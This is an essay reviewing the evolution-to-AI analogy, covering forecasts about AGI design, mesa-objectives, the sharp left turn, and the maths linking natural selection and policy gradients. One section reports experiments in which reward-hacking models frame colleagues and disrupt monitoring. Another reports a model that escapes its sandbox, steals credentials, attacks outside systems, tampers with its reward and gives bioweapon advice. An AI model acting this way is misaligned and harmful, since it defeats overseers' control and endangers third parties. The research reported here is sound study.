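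If a run takes three months and reveals only which of two designs did better, it yields one bit of information, and ten years of such runs yield 40 bits. Testing 1,000 designs side by side raises the ten-year total only to about 400 bits, because picking the best of 1,000 gives about 10 bits per run. Byrnes expects only dozens of bits from a search this slow, whereas AlphaStar's training drew on many gigabytes of information. He also finds it hard to believe that programmers would wait for years while the search made one tiny edit after another. They would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and run small tests, which is ordinary engineering.

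The calculation assumes that a search learns only how well each run ended. A gradient method can learn from individual steps, which is how AlphaStar's training got so much information. But to improve a learning rule this way, the method might have to trace a mistake to something the rule did months earlier, which is much harder than working out which move lost a battle.

The number of bits a search has to supply also depends on how much people have already written. Replying to Ngo, Byrnes guessed that the neocortex has dozens to hundreds of subregions, each predicting one sort of data from another. Specifying their connections and settings might take hundreds or low thousands of bits, but not millions. An automated search could provide some of these bits. People could also copy the layout from neuroanatomy, guess it once they understood the algorithm, or let the system look for useful connections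 as it ran.

Byrnes suspected that he and Ngo might agree on all this and differ only about what to call it. If a search sets the learning rate at 1.85 in region 72 and 1.24 in region 13, perhaps nobody can explain those values, but people still know how the algorithm learns. Byrnes thinks that is enough to make them its designers. But Ngo had claimed more. He expected training to determine much of how each module works inside, which would take more than a few thousand bits to specify.

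**Carrying knowledge over.** In Case 3, developers avoid some of the waiting by passing the system's knowledge from one version of the algorithm to the next. Byrnes argues that this requires a separate component to hold the knowledge, and that people have to design it. Since this component is a large part of how an AGI works, the search can only explore variations on a human design.

One commenter had already described a scenario in which the simulated genome includes an instruction for copying chunks of a learned brain into the offspring, and saw no reason why it wouldn't work. Byrnes worried that the learning rule and the learned content might be mixed together. A search could try to separate them by randomising different parts and observing the results, but that would take a lot of computing power, and a wrong guess would mean editing learned facts instead of the rule. He admitted that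 this didn't disprove the scenario, and said that with enough computing power one could even search blindly through machine instructions. But he thought approaches that need less computing power were more likely to succeed first, because thousands of students and employees can try small experiments, while perhaps only one giant government project could afford the blind search.

Byrnes briefly addresses Case 4, in which people build the starting knowledge directly. They would have to choose the data structures that hold it, which would leave little for a search to design.

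**Starting with knowledge and adding to it.** In Case 5, the outer algorithm produces a system that already understands the world and can keep learning without limit. Byrnes thinks the analogy has its best chance here, and he calls his argument against it the weakest in this part of the essay. He knows of no precedent in nature but grants that such a system is possible, since a running snapshot of an adult brain would be one. GPT-3 partly fit the description because it had plenty of knowledge, but in his view it could not keep adding to that knowledge indefinitely without further training.

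His first worry is that training may not reward learning separately from knowledge. Suppose developers reward a system for reading a biology textbook and answering questions on it. The system can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it knows, the less pressure there is on it to learn. Developers can easily reward knowledge alone by taking the book away, but Byrnes couldn't see how to reward learning alone. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold what a person knows, so the brain had to learn. Developers can't impose the same limit in Case 5, where the system has to start with terabytes of knowledge.

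This worry now looks overstated, at least for short texts. Most language models since GPT-3 have combined the two, and developers can test them on invented facts that the models couldn't already know. Byrnes's concern was closer to whether a network can keep learning for years without a change to its weights, and neither point shows that it can.

He also objects that Case 5 requires solving the central problem of AGI twice. The outer algorithm has to build an ever-growing understanding in the weights during training. Afterwards, the network has to do the same using only its temporary internal activity, by some other method that nobody understands. Byrnes expects developers to succeed with the outer algorithm and then take the obvious shortcut of leaving it on, which is Case 1.

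Rohin Shah doubted that a system would need to keep updating its weights during use, and suggested an external memory instead. He thought constant updates might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, but would be surprised if they helped by many orders of magnitude. He expected developers to update their systems between periods of use, each lasting days or more.

Byrnes's concern was what such a system could do at all, however much computing power it had. He gave the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles and gradually learns thousands of connected things, such as how a chain feels as it clicks onto a gear and what a loose chain is like for the rider. Knowledge in the brain comes to mind when it applies. Written notes could hold the same information, but the mechanic would get slower and miss more as the number of notes grew.

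Shah still thought an external memory could do this job. Ngo found the split between weights and memory odd, but it did not trouble Shah, because people may have a similar one. Adults seem to learn languages by a different process from children, and according to one theory, sleep moves the day's experiences into the brain's synapses.

### The price of a black box

Byrnes's last argument concerns how fast the finished system would run. If two trained networks have the same design, the processors running them carry out almost the same operations in the same order and only the numbers differ, even if one network predicts words and the other predicts pixels. But a processor calculating a fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, does completely different things from one running quicksort, which puts a list in order.

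Byrnes traces the contrast to how people made these programs. Programmers wrote the Fourier transform and quicksort as separate pieces of source code, and a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, produced efficient instructions for each. The two networks share one piece of source code. The compiler has no information about what their weights accomplish, so it produces a single routine that works for any weights.

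The Fourier transform and quicksort would behave like the networks if someone wrote both as inputs for the same universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can carry out any calculation one small step at a time. If two real computers simulated this machine, one for each algorithm, their processors would do nearly the same work and still produce the right answers, but they would take much longer, probably by many orders of magnitude. Byrnes also imagines the reverse, a "superintelligent compiler" that reads a huge trained network, detects that it is a convoluted imitation of computer memory, and rewrites it to use the chip's real memory. The program might then run a billion times faster. He expects nobody to have such a compiler before AGI.

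An automated search thus has to build everything out of the operations its designers gave it, which in a neural network are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. If the inner algorithm needs to sort a list and nobody foresaw this, the search has to build a sorting procedure out of multiplications. Sometimes the available operations happen to suit the task. For example, the attention mechanism in a Transformer is mathematically equivalent to one step of a type of Hopfield network, a model of associative memory. Byrnes doubts that the operations would suit everything an AGI has to do. He thinks it will need most of the kinds of calculation he sees in the brain, such as reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia and replay of past experience in the hippocampus, and that a poor fit for any of them could create a bottleneck for the whole system.

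This premise is in slight tension with his earlier claim that learning algorithms are simple. The more specialised parts an AGI needs, the more resources a single general routine will require, but people will also have more to design. Byrnes answers that programmers have already shown they can build learning algorithms with all these components.

The commenter who had questioned the comparison with flight thought that the slowdown might be modest. Developers can choose a network design that suits the best available hardware, and the network can then learn through training to use that hardware well. To make the question precise, the commenter asked how much one fixed circuit layout loses if it has to handle both the Fourier transform and quicksort. The loss is at most a factor of two, since one could build both circuits side by side. Adding a third algorithm and then others is a harder test,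 but the commenter expected a loss of well under tenfold for practically any algorithm that people care about.

Byrnes replied with the example of tree search, in which a program has to try out a line of play, keep track of where it is, go back and update its estimates. He could not see how a plain LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, would do this except by laboriously imitating a general-purpose computer. He agreed that someone could investigate the matter in more detail. He answered the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM by saying that people would come up with the better designs, as they always had.

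Neither of them had measurements, and their estimates are far apart. The Turing machine example is extreme, because a Turing machine takes one tiny step at a time while the chips that run neural networks perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Language models can also write and run ordinary code, so a network that needs to sort a long list can call a sorting program. This helps less with operations deep inside the network's own computation, such as replaying old experience, where a penalty could persist. With a tenfold penalty, building AGI by search would take more computing power but could still be possible, whereas a penalty of many thousands would probably rule it out.

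### How far Byrnes has changed his forecast

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes said he had not meant to belittle automated searches. He thought a few more of them might be enough to reach AGI, though he doubted it. He still argued that such searches are slow and so provide few bits of information, while an inscrutable black box would require many. On this view, a search could still find the last missing piece of an algorithm that people had otherwise written.

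The commenter who expected only a modest slowdown took the weak progress of meta-learning as a sign that a fully automated approach might need about 10³³ operations with foreseeable methods, rather than the 10²⁸ that had once seemed enough. The commenter expected this 100,000-fold increase to delay the approach but did not consider it proof that the approach would fail.

Byrnes returned to the comparison in a January 2025 review of the debate about sudden jumps in AI ability. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* recounts, he asked readers to replace evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the initial conditions for humanity and then stays away for 100,000 years. Ev corresponds to the programmers of an AGI, and what people learn during their lives corresponds to the AGI's training. This is the genome-as-code analogy again, with evolution recast as an engineer, and it fits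 his 2021 forecast.

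## What the analogy is used to say about AI goals and sudden gains in ability

Byrnes's story about Ev belongs to a separate dispute from his forecast about who will write an AGI's learning algorithm. Many people cite evolution to predict how a trained system will behave. One prediction is that a network trained on a reward may come to pursue a different goal, as people pursue many goals besides reproduction. Another is that the abilities of AI systems may jump suddenly, as human ability grew much faster than genes could change.

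### Red doors and ice cream

Hubinger et al. (2019) set out the goal inference carefully in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They consider a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This internal objective, which they call the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective, which is used to score the network in training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically there, so the reward cannot distinguish them. If the doors are later blue and the windows red, the agent that seeks red things goes to the windows.

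People are the paper's biological example. Natural selection produced brains that plan and pursue goals, but few people plan their lives around spreading their genes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this example central to a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily in the environment where it evolved. Then people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos, and the small difference between what they pursued and what had helped them survive grew large. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in a similar way once they have far more powerful technology.

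In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's core argument as the claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. On this argument, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would want ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

The history of one species is enough to show that a learner's goals can differ from what its outer algorithm favoured. It is much weaker evidence about how often they differ or by how much, and the book's conclusion depends on both.

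### Whether a network resembles a species or a person

Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that this argument shouldn't compare AI training with evolution. Pope thinks training corresponds instead to the learning a person does during their lifetime, because gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking. Evolution affected people's values only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's learning process and reward circuitry. Each person's values then formed through experience. If you already know someone's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, facts about natural selection won't help you predict their values.

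Pope also thinks human learning provides better evidence than evolution does. Billions of people with somewhat different brains and surroundings can be studied, while the species evolved once, under pressures we can only partly reconstruct. He roughly gave human learning about 60% of the weight on this question, evolution 4%, and everything else, including machine learning experiments, 36%. He later shifted much of the weight to those experiments.

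On this view, ice cream is a poor example of training gone wrong. When someone eats it, the brain's reward system responds to the sugar and fat, and the person comes to like ice cream, as reinforcement learning would predict. The mismatch is between the brain's reward and reproduction. The simulated animals of Singh and colleagues had a similar mismatch, because they found water rewarding although only eating raised their fitness. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer choosing a reward that fails to capture what they want. This is a serious problem, but it differs from a network being trained to pursue one goal and ending up pursuing another.

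Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that every child learns afresh, so people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker correspond to two training runs on different data, so comparing them cannot show how one trained network will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

Pope argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people want genetic fitness. No early human had the concept, so none could care about it more than others did, and selection cannot act on a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted a related difference from machine learning. Early humans couldn't infer from their senses that DNA exists, so a desire to spread it would have required an innate model of DNA in the brain. Language models, by contrast, read about most of the things their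 developers care about.

Pope does not claim that people simply pursue reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they love, because they already value things other than the activation of their reward circuitry. So even in the comparison he prefers, the learner wants something other than its reward. He thinks the gap is smaller and easier to predict than in the evolution analogy, since people tend to value the sorts of things they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out if given enormous power.

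Byrnes also thinks lifetime learning is the better comparison, but he still expects surprises. In his story, Ev carefully chooses innate drives that suit life on the savannah, such as an aversion to injury, a liking for sugar and an urge to explore. When she returns 100,000 years later, people are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game worlds without leaving the house. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. Ev would have struggled to foresee any of this, although she designed the learning algorithm and the rewards herself.

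This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the closer comparison removes the worry, but it depends heavily on Ev's absence. Developers who inspect a system and retrain it every few months have many chances to notice the first video game.

### Did evolution have a target?

The goal inference assumes that evolution selected for one thing, from which people then departed. Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, questioned this in 2023. He sees fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait in a given environment, and he thinks the favoured traits keep changing. Selection sometimes favours bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and at other times those that save energy by producing neither. A Go program's tactics also change during training, but it is rewarded for winning throughout. Sotala thinks selection gave people an assortment of motives, some closely tied to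 having children and others only loosely, so today's mixture need not be a departure from a single earlier goal.

One critic answered that the Go program is more like the bacteria than Sotala allows, because a trick that beats weak opponents earns reward early in training but stops working once opponents learn to defend against it. The critic also thought the argument didn't need a fixed target, as long as selection produces abstract drives, such as curiosity or fear of death, and people work out how to act on them. The drives behind the eradication of smallpox were ancient, but for most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. People then wiped out smallpox within a few generations.

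Sotala agreed about the behaviour but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that people in the ancient world would have understood a story about magicians working together to end a plague, even if they wondered why the magicians helped other tribes. If an AI system carried its motives into new situations similarly, he thought we would generally be happy with the result. He accepted that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount, but denied that human history shows that catastrophic change is the default.

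The smallpox example supports both of them up to a point. It shows that a system's actions can change radically while its motives stay the same, so good behaviour in familiar situations is limited evidence about behaviour in new ones. It also shows that the change can be welcome if the motives are good.

Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans at more than 10,000. He thinks only this score matters, and that condoms are a detail of how evolution achieved it. If intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but nobody has found any.

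Critics replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while the total population falls. One critic described a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species. To put numbers on this, suppose carriers always leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's reproduction by 20% once every member of the species has it. The gene still spreads to the whole population. If each non-carrier originally left one surviving offspring, each member now leaves an average of 0.88, and the species shrinks by 12% every generation.

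Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene this harmful could fail in the long run. His critics thought selection within a species was far stronger. They seem to be right about the biology, and people do knowingly have fewer descendants than they could. Cannell's example does show that an inner algorithm can have its own goals without producing a disaster by the outer algorithm's standards, although the evidence from humans is limited because people have had reliable contraception for only a short time.

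### Testing networks directly

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a selected system's goals can differ from what selection favoured, but says evolution can establish little more than this. Selection acts on inherited traits, whereas a training run produces a particular network. To make every adult want to maximise genetic fitness, the genome would have to specify an abstract goal that developed reliably whatever the person's upbringing. Evolution's failure at this extremely hard task reveals little about a method that can adjust all of a network's weights. That failure would be more relevant if developers could choose only the network's architecture and a few settings.

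The essay also argues that direct evidence has made the analogy obsolete. Evolution may have been useful evidence about AI in 2005, before researchers had systems they could test. The essay compares this to estimating casualties in a war. Most wars cause fewer than a million, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing the toll of the next war, but it would be absurd to use that figure for a war already under way when there are reports from the front.

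*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy with evolution but no theory that data could refute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training for a particular task is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if careful people kept breeding humans for friendliness, this might work far beyond present human abilities, though he expected it to fail eventually. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 4* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the chapter discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection, so they evidently think their conclusion holds despite the differences.

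A well-known experiment shows a problem like that of the red door. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The reward was correct in every training level, so this is a clean example of a network learning something that merely accompanied the reward.

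Recent experiments on language models mostly study a different failure, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating at a task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat during training on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, all with public weights, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes.

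In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. The models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and news articles, that described the loopholes. They then gave it ordinary instruction training and the programming problems, with no hints in the prompt. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat in this version. Afterwards the researchers gave them several tests of misaligned behaviour, including whether they would frame a colleague and whether they would disrupt monitoring.

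| Model and training run | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the colleague test. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect the Anthropic researchers had not found. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the explicit instructions, the largest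 GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned. These models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but their wider bad behaviour varied a lot between models and tests.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, including Hubinger, describe a much larger experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's infrastructure after describing that infrastructure as real. The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training.

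Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire for a high score. But it appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misconduct could not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

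This result doesn't fit the evolution argument neatly, because people care about things that once went along with fitness and mostly ignore fitness itself, whereas Hacker-Opus appears to care about something very close to its reward. Its developers wanted honest solutions to the tasks, but cheating also earned reward, so the experiment shows how far the effects of a flawed reward can spread. The coin experiment is closer to the evolution argument, because the agent's reward was correct and it still learned to pursue something else.

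Neither result establishes what goals a far more capable system would have. But in such experiments researchers can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes, which they cannot do with the analogy. In the Anthropic experiment, this kind of evidence makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the attacks. Qi and colleagues also found the model's misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests, so reassuring results from such tests deserve some caution.

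### The sharp left turn

The second inference is about sudden gains in ability. In a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he expects an AI system at some point to acquire abilities that work across many fields at once, and the methods that had kept it under control to fail at about the same time. He calls this scenario the sharp left turn.

His main example is human history. Our ancestors' brains evolved over millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their brains changed very little. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that people took up farming late in a roughly 50,000-year surge of progress, and that technology, including contraception, then advanced very fast by the standards of natural selection.

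Soares thinks abilities generalise more readily than good intentions. Someone who learns to reason well about tools can use much of the same skill to reason about crops or planets, because the same logic and physics apply to all three. Mistakes in that reasoning also tend to have visible consequences, such as a collapsed bridge. He sees nothing comparable that would push a system's values back towards what its designers wanted.

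The two inferences matter more together in this scenario, because a slight mismatch in goals may do little harm while a system is weak but become dangerous once its abilities grow faster than people can correct the mismatch.

### Pope's reply: what each lifetime learned was lost

Pope thinks the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most animal species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when its members die. Natural selection slightly changes which traits are common, and the next generation has to start learning again. Humans partly avoided this loss by teaching their children. Once culture could preserve even a small part of what people learned, knowledge could build up much faster than genes could change.

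Pope roughly estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters lasting culture, that is still the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, so he concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He considers this conservative, because each brain update is probably also better at accumulating information than one step of evolution.

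The estimate counts very different kinds of updates as if they were comparable. One step of selection acts on a whole population, while a single brain update may record almost nothing of lasting use. But Pope's argument requires only a huge gap between the two levels and the loss of nearly everything the faster level produced, not an exact figure.

AI training does not discard learning on this scale. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced. To recreate the human jump, developers would have to run a learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. They would also have to leave the learner unsupervised, with a training signal that took no account of what they wanted. Pope says no sane developer would do this, and that it would be a terrible use of computing power even for someone who cared only about performance.

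Pope points out that developers instead spend most of their computing power on one large training run and use small models to plan it. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run, let alone orders of magnitude more.

Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a search for initial weights from which a network can learn quickly, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation. Pope takes this as a sign that a gap of even several orders of magnitude between the two loops' computation is implausible.

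Developers do throw away some learning when they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses many times more computation than the last, so reusing the old computation would add little. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, far too little for a billionfold gain.

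Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI ability. AI systems could speed up their own improvement by contributing to AI research, or they could collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and he thinks researchers can study early versions of both in existing systems. He also expects gains in one field to spread less widely than Soares expects. He argues that people became capable in so many fields because culture and science kept giving them a wider range of things to learn from, so for an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly, its training data would have to broaden to match.

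Pope is also more hopeful that methods of controlling AI will keep working after such gains. He considered eight alignment techniques alongside eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimisers and more efficient ways to use a training budget, and expected no combination to fail catastrophically. He thought developers might have to retune their methods for a new architecture, but that the methods would still work. People made these advances one at a time, so they are limited evidence about a period in which AI systems produce improvements faster than anyone can check them.

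Pope's explanation of the human jump is persuasive, and it removes much of the evolutionary support for Soares's forecast. His claim that AI has already escaped the same bottleneck is less convincing. A language model keeps what it learns in training, but what it works out during a conversation is normally lost unless somebody saves it. If thousands of copies could keep and share what they learned in use, this would resemble the beginning of culture. The gain would probably be much smaller than the human one, because the models would already have learned from most of the culture people have written down. This possibility matters more if networks come to update their own weights in use, as Ngo forecasts.

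In a 2025 review, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he still thinks a sharp change could come when a system can learn by itself without limit. Such a system would produce new ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build further ideas on them. People already do this, and Byrnes thinks this is how they go beyond anything they were taught.

The review contrasts the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim. The opposite claim is also reasonable, because recognising a good outcome is often easier than bringing one about. A system may therefore learn what people value well before it is powerful enough to act on that knowledge.

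Pope's argument is strongest while developers can still correct the system as it learns, by choosing the data, running the experiments and deciding when to train again. Ev cannot make such corrections because she is away, and Byrnes considers it likely that some AGIs will eventually act with similar independence.

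## How alike natural selection and reinforcement learning are as algorithms

Critics of using evolution to predict AI goals argue partly that gradient descent and natural selection are different kinds of process. Equations can show how different they are, at least in simple cases. If reinforcement learning means any process that uses reward to find a good policy, natural selection is an example, with the genome as the policy and offspring as the reward. But methods that solve the same problem can work very differently, so comparing the rules they follow is more useful than deciding whether they share a name.

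### One equation for populations and learners

Suppose a population contains several types, and type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of it. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, gives the rate at which that share changes:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the fitness of type *i*, expressed as a growth rate, and *f̄* is the population average. A type spreads if it is fitter than average, but it spreads slowly while it is rare because few parents carry it. In the earlier fox example, half the foxes have thick coats, which give them a 10% advantage. Under the equation, their share of the population rises at first by about 2.4 percentage points per generation.

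The same equation can describe a single learner. Now *p*ᵢ is the probability that the learner picks action *i*, and the action's expected reward *r*ᵢ takes the place of fitness. Many policies compute these probabilities from adjustable scores called logits, using the softmax formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ). When the logits change, the probabilities change at the rate

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(d*y*ᵢ/d*t* − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ d*y*ⱼ/d*t*)

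so everything depends on how the learning method moves the logits.

The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on expected reward, which is *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). The natural policy gradient also allows for the fact that the same change in a logit may alter the probabilities a lot or hardly at all. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures this sensitivity. For a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient equals that matrix times the list of rewards. The two matrices cancel, and each logit rises at the rate *r*ᵢ, give or take a constant that softmax ignores. Putting this into the formula above gives

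d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

which is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, set out this derivation. With the ordinary gradient, *p*ᵢ enters twice, once from the softmax and once from the gradient, so rare actions change much more slowly.

Suppose an agent has three actions and only the rarest earns a reward.

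| Action | Probability | Reward | Change per unit time, replicator rule | Change per unit time, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | −0.0090 | −0.00083 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0 | −0.0009 | +0.00065 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0099 | +0.00018 |

At first, the good action grows 55 times faster under the replicator rule than under the ordinary gradient. With the gradient, even the worthless uncommon action initially gains more than the good one, because it picks up probability that the common action loses. The good action reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time under the replicator rule and about 61 under the ordinary gradient. A larger step size wouldn't fix this, because the replicator rule is only three times as fast once all three actions are equally likely, so a step size that made up for the slow start would be far too large later.

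Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this slowness matters when conditions change. Their example is a coin game in which a player wins by matching an opponent, who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time the opponent switches, a learner using the ordinary gradient plays heads almost every time, so it is slow to start playing tails. When they added a third action that forfeits the round, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. Hedge, a learner that follows a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, had a nearly constant shortfall.

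They fixed this by moving the logits as the natural gradient would and using the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. The match with the replicator equation is then exact only if every logit can move independently. In a neural network, a weight change that favours an action in one situation also alters what the agent does in others, an effect the simple equation doesn't include.

The replicator rule also has a drawback when an agent learns from actions it samples. If the agent tries a rare action once in 100 attempts, its step on that attempt must be 100 times larger to follow the equation on average. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this factor cancels in the ordinary softmax gradient, so its updates vary less. A large natural population has less of this problem because members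 of every type reproduce at the same time.

Economists had found a similar link decades earlier. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a version of a learning model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had published in the 1950s. In a simple rule of this kind, a reward of 0.1 raises the probability of the rewarded action by a tenth of the gap between that probability and 1, so a probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.109. The other probabilities shrink to keep the total at 1. Averaged over all the actions the learner might take, the change in each action's probability is again *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). Börgers and Sarin showed that, under stated conditions, their learning model converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, so Thorndike's law of effect and natural selection have the same mathematics for at least one simple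 learner.

Selection can also act on whole policies inside a language model. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to respond as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

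In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The training questions were ones the Chinese-reasoning policy could answer, and the reward depended only on the final answers. Reasoning in Chinese still rose from about 40% of responses to over 90%. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because organisms inherit it along with a useful one. The researchers built the competing policies into the model, so their experiments show that reinforcement learning can work like selection but not how often it does.

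### Mutation without a gradient

Evolution strategies take their name from biology, but they were designed to optimise numbers. The method starts with one network with weights *θ* and makes *N* copies. It adds random noise *ε*ᵢ, scaled by a small number *σ*, to the weights of each copy, and measures the copy's reward *R*ᵢ. The estimated gradient is then

(1/*Nσ*) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

and the original network takes a step in that direction. The sum gives more weight to changes that scored well, so it points towards improvement. With a single weight *w* and a reward of 2*w*, for example, the average of 2(*w* + *σε*) × *ε*/*σ* is exactly 2, the slope of the reward.

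This formula estimates the slope of the noisy copies' average reward, which is smoother than the reward of one network. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the method can therefore handle rewards that jump suddenly and systems for which nobody can calculate a gradient.

Evolution strategies resemble natural selection less than their name implies. The mutated copies of the network have no offspring, and the algorithm discards them all after each step. Recent versions also subtract the average reward from each copy's reward, so a copy that did worse than average pushes the network in the opposite direction from its own mutation. Natural selection has no equivalent, since a harmful mutation in one animal doesn't cause others to inherit its opposite.

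Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure closer to ordinary mutation. A computer adds a small random number to every weight of one network. It always accepts the change if the error *U* falls or stays the same, and if *U* rises by Δ*U* it accepts the change with probability exp(−*β*Δ*U*), where *β* sets how strict the selection is. For very small mutations of size *σ*, the weights *x* follow

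d*x*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2)∇*U* + random noise

where ∇*U* is the gradient of the error. This is gradient descent with noise. Small mutations are about equally likely to raise or lower the error, but the procedure rejects some of those that raise it, so on average the network moves downhill. In simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

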